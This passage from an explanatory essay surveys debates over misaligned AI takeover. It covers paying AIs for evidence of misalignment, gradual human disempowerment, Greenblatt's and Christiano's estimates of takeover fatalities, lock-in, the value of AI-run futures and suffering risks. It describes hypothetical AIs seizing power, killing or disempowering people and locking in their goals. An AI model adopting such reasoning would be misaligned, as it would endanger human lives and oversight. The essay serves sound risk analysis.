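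Redwood Research suggests that companies could put money into a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay there until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Companies could also adopt rules about when they will be honest with AIs. But as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains, it is hard to find commitments that a company definitely won't regret, and breaking one would damage the trust they are meant to build.

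Even perfect trust wouldn't guarantee a worthwhile deal. *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* points out that a technology company has no authority to promise away humanity's distant future. If AI advances quickly, an AI may soon go from being controllable without a deal to being so strong that it wouldn't accept one. People may also be unable to verify an AI's promise not to attempt a takeover. The post therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon, such as an immediate payment for verifiable evidence of misalignment.

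Deals seem most useful with AIs that are already unlikely to rebel because they are weak or easily satisfied. They are still worth trying, since the payments would be small and the information gained could be very valuable. But deals would offer little protection against a powerful AI with linear values, which is when people would need it most.

### Losing control without a seizure

People could also lose control without any AI attempting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI takes over these roles one by one, there will be less pressure on these systems to serve human interests, and votes and consumer choices will have less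 effect on them.

A bank might let an AI decide who gets a loan. The AI slightly overvalues profit, but it is cheaper and more accurate than the staff, so rival banks copy it, and soon nobody can afford to go back. A newspaper adopts an AI that slightly overvalues readers' attention, and a ministry adopts one that slightly overvalues whatever it can measure. Later, the bank's directors and the minister rely on AI advice to decide whether these systems are working well. No single step looks like a loss of control, but if each of 30 such steps reduced people's influence by 5% of what remained, they would end up with about a fifth of what they started with.

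Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to reinforce one another. AI-run companies with great economic power could influence politics and culture, which would make it easier to hand more of the economy to AI. They think this could permanently disempower humanity.

The five factors don't help much here, because no AI has to weigh taking over against obeying. An AI's inhibitions about lying or violence may never apply, since people hand over each function willingly. A small error that would be harmless in one company can matter more when thousands of systems share it and people gradually lose the ability to correct it.

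One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and could ask loyal AIs to warn them of this danger and help prevent it. The objection is strong if the AIs care about their users' interests as a whole. It is weaker if each AI cares only about its own narrow task, or if anyone who slows down to consult people would lose out to competitors. Ownership and votes also depend on courts, police and officials to enforce them, and AI may be doing those jobs by then.

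Gradual disempowerment might not feel like a catastrophe to the people living through it. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish a loss of political control, which may leave people largely free in their personal lives, from a loss of autonomy, in which they can no longer make meaningful choices about their own future. Gradual disempowerment could begin as the milder loss and turn into the worse one, and people might not notice until they tried to reverse a decision and couldn't.

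## What would happen to the people alive at the time

Misaligned AIs that took over might kill everyone, or they might leave people alive but no longer in control. The outcome would depend mostly on how much people interfered with the AIs' goals and on whether the AIs cared about people at all.

### The case for extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares considers a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to people. It could start its own projects slightly sooner by burning plants, animals and human bodies for energy. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. Soares argues that it wouldn't have to choose between these sources, because it would gain from any source that yielded more energy than it took to collect.

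People could also threaten the AI, because having built one superintelligence, they might build another that competed with it. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. The AI also wouldn't need people as workers or trading partners for long. The number of horses fell sharply once people had cars, and many of the remaining horses are kept alive because people like them.

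Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Hiscott (2025) compares our situation to that of orangutans, which most people would like to thrive but whose habitat people still destroy because they want the land. According to a review in the New Zealand magazine *The Listener*, a superintelligence might kill people by, for example, turning all organic matter into computing resources or boiling the oceans dry by using them as coolant.

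According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leadership would put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That figure allows for the chance that AI never takes over, so they must consider extinction at least that likely if it does.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that the argument should include numbers. He guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He argues that burning the biosphere would hardly speed it up, and that a very powerful AI could guard against human rivals with less than a trillionth of what it owned. Christiano thinks fast industrial growth that ruins the climate is a more plausible cause of death than a shell around the Sun, but that avoiding this would also take few resources. He puts the chance that an AI takeover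 kills billions at about 50%.

The orangutan comparison is weaker if he is right, because people would have to give up a lot of valuable land to leave every forest standing. Soares accepts that the argument from indifference isn't enough to show that everyone would die. That conclusion also requires that the AI not care about people even slightly.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt offers numerical guesses about these outcomes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, but as alive if they agree to continue as "uploads", digital copies of their brains running on a computer. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years.

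AIs that expanded their industry as fast as possible would make the Earth uninhabitable, and everyone would die unless the AIs had some motive to prevent it. But Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A patient AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It might keep people alive by moving them into shelters while it wrecked the rest of the planet. Preserving the Earth as well would take more of those resources, though probably still less than a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads might take around a trillionth.

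His estimate then goes roughly as follows:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. Greenblatt lowers this to 15% because the AIs might care much more than slightly. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore about 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%.
3. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly. This raises the chance that most people survive the industrial expansion to about 75%. In the other 25% of cases a large share of people die, including 15% in which everyone does.
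4. The AIs might actively want to kill people or alter them drastically, perhaps because people featured so heavily in their training. This adds a 4% chance of extinction.
5. Taking or keeping power might involve mass killing, for instance with a pandemic. This adds another 5%.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, mostly in the takeover itself. That adds roughly 26 percentage points to the expected death toll, bringing it to about half of all people.

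Greenblatt gives three main reasons why a slight motive to keep people alive might not be enough. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. An AI might also neglect something it cares about so little, as people and organisations often neglect minor priorities that would take little effort. Finally, AIs might be competing with one another. If two AIs are at war, the one that stops to build shelters could lose everything, even though both would lose almost nothing by agreeing to the same delay. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

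### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Greenblatt's result depends heavily on the 85% in the first step, which a commenter on the notes would put at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that slight concern saves people from the industrial expansion falls from 72% to about 13%.

In a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only a tiny amount to spare them. But he thinks that making it care a little is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to writing an operating system that is usually an old version of DOS but occasionally Windows 11, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

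Christiano points out that people care a little about all sorts of things. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, so he thinks it would be strange to be sure they include no concern for the civilisation that built it. *Niceness is unnatural* replies that human kindness depends on many details, and that these would probably be so different in a very different mind that people wouldn't recognise the result as kindness.

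Language models start from human writing, and their developers reward them for being kind, so it seems more likely than not that some of this would influence a later system's goals. Yudkowsky's comparison would be persuasive only if developers had to write kindness into an AI from nothing. However, as the commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues, a takeover would be some evidence that training had gone badly. An AI with good enough values to look after people might never have seized power.

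What happened to people would depend heavily on how severe the misalignment was. A paperclip maximiser would spare people only if someone else gave it a reason to. An AI that took over but weighted human values only slightly wrongly would probably care about people's survival far more than the estimate requires.

### From caring slightly to paying the cost

Even an AI that cared slightly about people might not act on that concern. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He says that asking an AI to leave a gap for that light is like asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault would refuse.

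But Arnault has a reason to refuse that the AI may not have. If he gave $77 to each of the eight billion people who could ask, he would need over $600 billion. An AI would have only one Earth to spare. Billionaires also do pay for some things they find interesting or important.

A more serious objection is that even a small share of the universe is enormous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites figures that put about four billion galaxies within reach. A billionth of that is four galaxies, or roughly 400 billion stars. But an AI that cared slightly about people might not give them even that share. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer that people live and still always find something it would rather do with the stars.

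The commenter who doubted the 85% imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to save them. If saving them means losing 400 billion stars, the AI will let everyone die. It also wouldn't keep them as uploads if that meant giving up perhaps 400 million stars.

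Greenblatt replies that AIs may be willing to give up a billionth of their resources for people to survive, however much that turns out to be. This is a stronger kind of caring than merely preferring that people survive if everything else is equal. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the people who already existed.

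The disagreement is partly about how the AI's concern for people grows with its resources. Suppose an AI gives weight w to keeping people alive and 1 − w to the share of all reachable resources that it uses for other things. If keeping people alive uses a share c of those resources, the AI will do it whenever w is greater than (1 − w)c. If c is a billionth, a weight of one in a million is about a thousand times what is needed. For the AI that counts points per star, however, its other interests grow with the size of the universe while its concern for people stays fixed.

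Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would treat "don't kill them" as something close to a rule or as one use of resources to compare with all others. Many people treat it as close to a rule, and an AI trained on human writing could pick up the same attitude. But Greenblatt's argument that an AI that cared slightly about people would give them a small share of its resources depends on this attitude, and an AI with purely linear values might not have it.

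### What a distorted concern would preserve

An AI might care about something close to people without wanting to keep them as they are. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even people who love nature might remove mosquitoes and agonising parasites from it if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise alter people to suit its other preferences.

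Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples, which they don't intend as predictions, of how an AI could misunderstand the idea of free people getting what they want. It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or let their values change but steer the changes towards its own tastes. It might count all animals as people almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

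Christiano thinks such examples make kindness look harder than it is. Suppose people discovered a weaker alien species and wanted to help it. If the aliens said that the proposed help would be as bad as murder, most people would try something else, and they wouldn't need a perfect theory of alien welfare to do so. Soares worries more about help that the aliens would accept at every step but that would leave them in a situation they would never have chosen at the start.

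Christiano's reply is strong against the crudest failures, since an AI with any interest in people's wishes could ask them what they want. It is less effective against slow manipulation, which changes people and therefore their answers. An AI with a slightly distorted idea of consent could therefore be more dangerous to people's character than to their lives.

A very moral AI could be dangerous too. Suppose it cared about all possible minds and concluded that some could be far happier, wiser and more creative than people. It might then treat humanity roughly as people treat the squirrels in a valley they are about to flood for a dam. It would think something more valuable was at stake, even though it didn't hate people, and it would see any delay in creating the better minds as morally bad. Giving equal weight to every mind above a certain level wouldn't necessarily help, because the AI might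 fill the universe with minds just above that level.

Most human moral traditions reject killing someone to make room for a happier replacement. An AI that absorbed this principle might protect people even if it had no particular fondness for them. One commenter on Soares's essay thinks that training on human culture is likely to produce respect for the boundaries of existing beings, and that this respect would protect a civilisation of octopuses just as well.

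### Whether the outcome would be all or nothing

An expected death toll of 50% could mean that half of humanity is certain to die, or that there is an even chance that everyone dies or no one does. Greenblatt's estimate lies somewhere between these two cases. One critic of the estimate expects an outcome much closer to all or nothing, because people would fight machines that were boiling the oceans, and if they didn't defeat the AI early, it would have a reason to exterminate them.

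Societies also tend to limit damage until their defences fail, and then suffer far more. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. The critic thinks an AI would need an unlikely combination of abilities and motives to kill billions and then leave the rest alone. On this view, the expected share of people killed in a takeover is about 89%, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50%.

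This is a good reason to expect fewer outcomes in the middle, but a weaker reason to expect more deaths overall, because a much stronger AI might leave people no chance to fight. Greenblatt points out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that if an AI can build up power gradually, killing people early may only provoke a stronger response. But human coup leaders usually need a population to rule, and an AI might not. The danger of mass killing is probably greatest with an AI strong enough to win a war but too weak to be sure of winning without one.

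### Outside reasons to spare people

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them because others did. The simplest reason would be trade. If the AI expected to meet alien civilisations, it might keep people alive, or at least store scans of their brains, in case the aliens would pay for them. For this to be worthwhile, only a few of the civilisations it met would have to be interested.

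Other versions involve "acausal trade", in which two agents who can't communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a bargain. For example, a successful human civilisation elsewhere in a very large universe might treat some AIs well because it expected similar AIs to spare people. It might also run simulations of AIs that believed they had taken over, and reward those that were kind. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a small reason to behave well.

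Greenblatt and Christiano give these arguments considerable weight because an AI would have to give up very little to spare people. Greenblatt thinks they may account for more of his optimism than the possibility that an AI would be kind. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored brains to aliens, but says that most people would consider the process a kind of death. He calls one of the more theoretical arguments "mumbojumbo". The commenter who doubted the 85% figure sees about a 1% chance that an AI would spare people because of a bargain with surviving humans elsewhere, who might be too few to offer much. The same commenter sees a 5–10% chance that it would spare people for the reasons involving aliens.

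The theoretical arguments deserve less weight than ordinary trade because they depend on the AI accepting a disputed theory of rational choice, and on someone far away caring enough about these particular people to give something up for them. Still, they are the main hope for people if the AI's own goals have nothing to do with people.

### Survival without control

Life after a takeover might be comfortable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. If it kept them at all, it could look after them very well with a small share of its resources. The output of a single star like the Sun would give each of eight billion people more than 2,000 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. People might have excellent medicine, very long lives and plenty of freedom in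 their personal affairs.

But they couldn't expand beyond their share. Nobody could grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge, because that would take more matter than the AIs allowed. In the very distant future, as usable energy ran out, a small share would support fewer people for less time than a large one.

If Greenblatt's figures are right, AIs that differed widely in generosity would all keep people alive without giving them control. This would be true of an AI that gave people a billionth of its resources and of one that gave them a hundredth, ten million times as much. A less generous AI might offer only shelters on a ruined Earth. A commenter on the essay instead calls survival without control a very fragile equilibrium, because AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power.

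Many researchers would call even the comfortable version a catastrophe, partly because the AIs would use the rest of the universe for whatever they valued. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy for humanity to live in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars. One of Soares's critics replies that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about distant galaxies, so it would be misleading to tell them they will almost certainly die if the real loss is a distant galaxy. Soares suspects that people would care more about the wider future if they thought it over.

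Someone who cares only about people alive today also has good reason to fear a takeover that stops short of extinction. Greenblatt's average of 35% deaths in such takeovers would mean about 2.8 billion people killed. The survivors would depend permanently on the AIs' goodwill. Nobody could stop the AIs if they gradually changed people's characters, reduced their share or decided to use the Sun for something else.

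## How much the long-run future would be worth

How much a takeover would harm the distant future depends partly on whether anyone could ever reverse it. Past regimes that hoped to last forever have failed to do so. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, ended after 12 years. If a misaligned AI's rule were equally short, it could be terrible for people alive at the time but would matter much less to a civilisation that might last for billions of years.

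### How one set of values could last

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admits that his case for this stability, or “lock-in”, was hand-wavy and lacked an in-depth technical report. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman try to supply one in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

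The institution would first have to store its values accurately. Digital copies make this easy, because computers can compare them bit by bit and keep the majority value. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of getting a given bit wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million. The institution could also store entire minds. A future government could wake one and ask what it thinks of a new technology, which nobody can do with the writers of the Bible.

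The institution would then need workers who stayed loyal. Human officials have goals of their own and eventually die. If its workers were AIs, the institution could regularly reset them to a tested state, have them check one another, and consult fresh copies of the original about difficult decisions. If a philosophical argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could forbid them to think about it.

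Finally, it would have to survive its enemies. Forethought considers an institution that starts with uncontested military and economic power. It could watch for rivals, keep copies of everything important in many places and leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Powerful aliens might still overthrow it, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. Its values might also drift. An AI that stored its goals separately from its knowledge could learn new facts without changing its goals, but people don't seem to store the two separately, and AIs might not either.

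Forethought thinks it is probably possible, leaving aliens aside, to build a society that stays stable for a trillion years. This estimate doesn't cover whether anyone will build one. But a civilisation may get locked in without anyone planning it. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of falling into a state it could never leave, it would have a 99% chance of doing so within 5,000 years.

A misaligned AI that had taken over would already have the power this argument requires, and a strong reason to keep its goals unchanged. However, it would need to make copies and successors that shared those goals, and people failed to solve that same problem when they built it. A superintelligence would probably be better at this than people, but an AI with muddled, half-formed goals might not know which of them to preserve.

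### Soares's scale of outcomes

If the values that steer the future can last that long, it matters a great deal what they produce. Nate Soares uses a scale with seven levels:

| Outcome | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but still full of glorious human civilisations |
| Pretty good | Worse, but at least as good as a universe full of fairly happy present-day lives |
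| Conscious meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares expects misaligned superintelligence to lead mostly to "unconscious meh", where space is filled with something like microscopic paperclips and nobody is there to enjoy them. He puts the chance of a strong dystopia close to zero. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill likewise counts both misaligned AI takeover and human extinction as futures worth roughly nothing.

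Like Yudkowsky, Soares thinks the future could be good without looking human. He would be delighted to share the galaxy with digital people and aliens, including an imaginary species of ant-people who would lay eggs in his corpse. He expects the average alien civilisation to create a much better future than a misaligned AI would, because aliens would have evolved by a process similar to the one that produced human values.

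His "misaligned" category covers any superintelligence that isn't aligned with what people would ideally want, so it includes an AI whose goals are nearly right. His low expectations for the category depend on the errors being severe. He thinks that training an AI to be good at chosen tasks will leave it with goals that hardly overlap with human ones. This fear is reasonable for an AI that learned only from games, but less convincing for one that first learned from human writing.

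### Whether unaligned AIs could create value anyway

The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that a future run by unaligned AIs might be about as good as one run by people, if total utilitarianism is true. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. The strangeness of an AI's goals doesn't matter in itself. A person's enjoyment of a luxury watch counts, even though a watch is hardly a nobler thing to want than a paperclip. If AIs consciously enjoyed making paperclips, their enjoyment would count too.

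Barnett suspects that sophisticated AIs would be conscious whether or not anyone aligned them. Octopuses and people both seem to be conscious, and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. On many theories, consciousness is also a kind of information processing that a computer could carry out. But Soares thinks human consciousness was an accident of our evolutionary history that an AI's training would be very unlikely to repeat. He is about 90% confident that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. Nobody has a good enough theory of consciousness to justify much confidence either way.

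Barnett's other main argument is that people aren't total utilitarians. Most would rather leave a wilderness alone than fill it with happy beings, and they spend far more on their own families than on strangers. If people kept control, a small and very rich human population might use most of the resources for its own consumption. A far larger population of AIs might contain more well-being, and AIs that learned moral ideas from human writing might care more about total well-being than people do. He concludes that, by utilitarian standards, alignment has an unclear and perhaps roughly neutral effect on the long-run future.

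Barnett's critics reply that most of the well-being in a good future would come from people who set out to create it. Suppose a computer running wonderful experiences produces 1,000 times as much well-being as the same computer doing ordinary work. A civilisation that devoted 1% of its computers to wonderful experiences would then produce about 11 times as much well-being as one that devoted none. So a few human utilitarians with a small share of the resources could produce more well-being than everyone else combined. Barnett answers that selfish happiness counts as well, so an AI that gave itself intense bliss would add as much well-being as an altruist who gave that bliss to someone else.

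One critic makes the case for human control with a simple model, in which there are a million possible values and a civilisation divides its resources equally among 1,000 of them. You know that your own values are among those that people hold, so a human civilisation gives them a thousandth of its resources. If an AI civilisation picks its 1,000 values at random, yours have a one-in-1,000 chance of being included, so their expected share is only a millionth. But the AIs' values wouldn't be random if they came largely from human writing. If there were a 50% chance that yours were included, the human civilisation would be only twice as good for you, not 1,000 times.

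Barnett also asks why the next generation of humans should be any more trustworthy than AIs. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so human values can change a great deal. This is a fair objection to assuming that human control will preserve present values. Still, people are similar to one another, which gives some reason to expect our values to overlap more with those of future humans than with those of AIs.

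### How the verdict depends on what matters

Paul Christiano distinguishes whether an AI can suffer or flourish, and so ought to be treated well, from whether it would be good to fulfil its goals on a vast scale. These questions are easy to confuse, but the answer could be yes to the first and no to the second, just as a person can deserve kindness without being fit to rule the world. Christiano thinks people who would gladly hand the future to AI imagine it as humanity's child. He suggests it could just as well resemble a corporation, spreading through space in pursuit of some odd version of profit.

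The value of the future depends separately on whether the AIs would be conscious and whether they would care about anyone's welfare. Conscious AIs that cared only about paperclips might create some happiness as a side effect, and AIs that weren't conscious might, in principle, fill the universe with happy beings if that were one of their goals. A slightly misaligned AI is more likely than a paperclip maximiser to create happiness on purpose, since it would probably have some version of concern for welfare.

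For other people, the answer depends mainly on whether human survival matters in itself. Some would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, even if billions of people died as a result, to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Someone who cared only about people alive today would refuse. The table shows how several moral views might judge a future run by misaligned AIs.

| What matters most | If the AIs aren't conscious | If the AIs are conscious and live well |
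|---|---|---|
| Total conscious well-being | Nearly worthless, unless they create happy beings | Perhaps as good as a human-run future |
| Fulfilled preferences, conscious or not | Perhaps as good as a human-run future | Perhaps as good as a human-run future |
| Particular goods, such as friendship and art | Probably worth little | Depends on whether they pursue those goods |
| Survival of the human species | Terrible if people die out | Terrible if people die out |
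| The lives of people alive today | Depends on how the AIs treat them | Depends on how the AIs treat them |

Some value could also arise by accident. Almost any ambitious AI would acquire knowledge and build complex things, and some philosophers think knowledge and complexity are good in themselves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that such by-products probably wouldn't be enough for a mostly great future. An AI that wanted knowledge only for its other goals would stop acquiring it once it had enough, just as someone who uses books only to become well read will own far fewer than someone who wants as many as possible.

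These uncertainties make a definite figure hard to defend, but they are a reason not to assume that an AI-run future is worth exactly zero. For example, someone might think that AIs have an even chance of being conscious, that a future of conscious AIs would be half as good as a human-run one, and that unconscious AIs would create nothing of value. That person should value the AI-run future at about a quarter of the human-run one.

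### How good a human-run future would be

A quarter of the value of a human-run future could be a lot or very little, depending on what people would do with the universe. *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that futures that people would welcome may capture only a small part of the possible value.

They score futures on a scale where 0 is human extinction with no valuable successor and 1 is a "best feasible future", in which things go exceptionally well. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great".

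Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, science keeps advancing, and nature flourishes. Most people would be thrilled with this, but on linear values a society that stays in one solar system achieves almost none of the value it could, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way with the best possible lives would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

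Even a very large future could go wrong. People might own digital minds as property, much as they own software today, and leave them far worse off than they could have been. They might also choose bliss over friendship and knowledge, or the reverse. Either choice could be a huge waste, depending on what matters, and the people living in such a future might never notice the mistake.

#### Value as a product of factors

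MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product of its factors than a sum. If ten factors each reach 90% of their ideal level, their average is 0.9 but their product is about 0.35. If nine factors are perfect and the tenth is at 0.1, the average is 0.91 and the product is 0.1. In a model that multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is about 0.03.

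If the value of the future is a product of several factors, a future could be excellent in most ways and still lose most of its potential. But the figures depend heavily on how one sets up the model. Dividing "freedom" into freedom of speech and freedom of movement would add a factor and lower the product, even though the future itself would be the same. With 437 factors at 0.9, the future would be worth about 10^−20 of its potential, mostly because the model has so many factors.

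The factors may also rise and fall together, because a wise society would probably handle many issues well. If all five factors in the model always had the same value, the expected value of the future would be 1/6, or about 0.17, instead of 0.03.

A critic of the model objects that it leaves out futures worse than extinction, since multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one. Letting the factors be negative doesn't solve this, because two terrible failures would then multiply to a positive score. Calculating the good and the bad separately and subtracting the bad from the good would make more sense. Under that method, increasing humanity's power could lower the future's value if people used that power to spread suffering.

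#### Which moral views are hard to satisfy

Forethought argues that few plausible moral views would be satisfied by a common-sense utopia, though people with satiable values might consider it good enough. For example, if there is a limit to how good the universe as a whole can be, and the universe already contains countless alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to come near that limit, so value would in practice be linear in that contribution.

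The limit might instead apply only to humanity's own contribution. Suppose we count good and bad things separately, with equal limits, and one star's worth of utopia or horror gets at least halfway to its limit. Then a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars could lose half its value because of what happened around one of them.

Adding up everything good and bad before applying the limit avoids this problem but creates another. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by good elsewhere, adding a single happy solar system would make the future count as mostly great. Forethought considers this implausible, which seems right.

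Forethought also admits that its conclusion is counterintuitive. If no easy path leads to a great future, people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were guaranteed. Many people would find this absurd and could reasonably take it as evidence against the moral views that imply it, though every alternative theory has problems too.

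#### What this means for the loss from misaligned AI

In Forethought's second essay, MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, is worth 5–10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% in an earlier book. If he is right, a misaligned takeover that made the future worthless would lose only that 5–10% of the best feasible future's value, because people would probably have failed to achieve the rest anyway.

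Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future is worth 0.1 on average if it does, where 1 is the best possible future. The expected value is then 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. That doesn't mean it would be 36 times as useful to work on, because people may have a much better idea of how to prevent a takeover than of how to create an ideal civilisation.

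Human-run futures would have a large advantage if reflection made people's values converge with one another but not with those of AIs. Forethought finds this less plausible than it seems. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover and act on, AIs might do so too. Otherwise, people's values may end up as far apart as those of Carlsmith's rival factions of utilitarians.

This argument narrows the gap between people and AIs only if a tiny range of futures would be very good. If the range is broad, two people could be happy with each other's choices without agreeing about every detail, and their shared human nature would matter much more.

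### When trade could recover the loss

People with different values can each get most of what they want without agreeing. Forethought imagines some people who would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia and others who want as much well-being as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and each would have a future close to its ideal.

Trade is harder when both sides have linear values, because each wants every galaxy. They might still agree on a "hybrid good" that serves both. For example, if one side values only bliss and the other only wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

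Forethought focuses on trade between people, but the same reasoning can apply to an AI with partly human values. For example, people might own 1% of the resources and an AI 99%, both with linear values, and a hybrid use of resources might give people 80% of the value of their own ideal use. The AI will accept a deal only if it gets at least as much value as it would from using its 99% for its own ideal. The maximum value people could get therefore depends on how much value the AI loses when resources go to the hybrid use instead.

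| Loss to the AI per unit used for the hybrid | Share of all resources used for the hybrid | Value for people |
|---|---|---|
| No hybrid exists | – | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 80% |

In the last case, an AI might want a distorted kind of friendship that it could combine with the real kind with almost no loss. People would get 80 times as much value as they could by themselves. But values that sound similar aren't always easy to combine. Forethought points out that two groups who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, since nobody can worship both gods at once. An AI with a slightly different idea of the perfect mind might also gain nothing from a compromise.

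People would also need something to trade. An AI that had already seized everything wouldn't have to trade for their 1%. Trade is therefore most promising before a takeover, or among several AIs that respect one another's property. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts much more reliable, but warns that whoever has power might ban what others value most, or use threats that leave everyone worse off. If only a few people or AIs hold power, it is less likely that any of them has good values to bargain for.

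An AI that cared even a little about human values might make the same compromise without being offered anything in return. In the last row of the table, the hybrid gives people 80% of the value they could get, while the AI loses only 0.5% of the value it could get. An AI that gave human values 0.7% of the total weight and its own values the rest would therefore use all its resources on the hybrid. If no hybrid existed, the same AI would use them all on its own values. A small amount of concern for human values could thus preserve most of the future's value or almost none of it, depending on how well the same use of resources can satisfy both sets of values.

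### What AI researchers expect

The 2023 survey of 2,778 experts mentioned earlier, run by the research group AI Impacts, also asked AI researchers how human-level AI would affect humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, and the average was 9%.

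About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The question covered all advanced AI, not only misaligned AI, so the answers don't show how researchers would rate a future after a takeover. The question's example of an extremely good outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing. A common-sense utopia would qualify, though it would score close to zero on a linear view. Researchers who seem optimistic in the survey may therefore agree with Forethought about what will probably happen and disagree only about how good it would be.

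## Nearly aligned AI and the risk of vast suffering

A universe of paperclips would contain nothing good, but it might not contain much suffering either. Some futures could be far worse. Researchers call events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale "s-risks", and they disagree about how likely these are. Soares thinks there is almost no chance of a future about as bad as physically possible, while *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that s-risks are about as likely as human extinction.

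An AI with nearly right goals might be more likely to cause such suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with people. Brian Tomasik, writing on the website Reducing Suffering, calls the nearly right case a near miss. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to make creatures that can suffer, unless they help it make paperclips. An AI that cares about minds might make trillions of them and get their welfare wrong. The harm therefore might not shrink steadily as an AI's goals get closer to human ones.

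DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* applies this to training. Most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so most failed attempts at alignment won't produce an AI that wants more of it. But training that almost succeeds makes the AI care a great deal about suffering, and one further error could make it seek suffering instead of preventing it.

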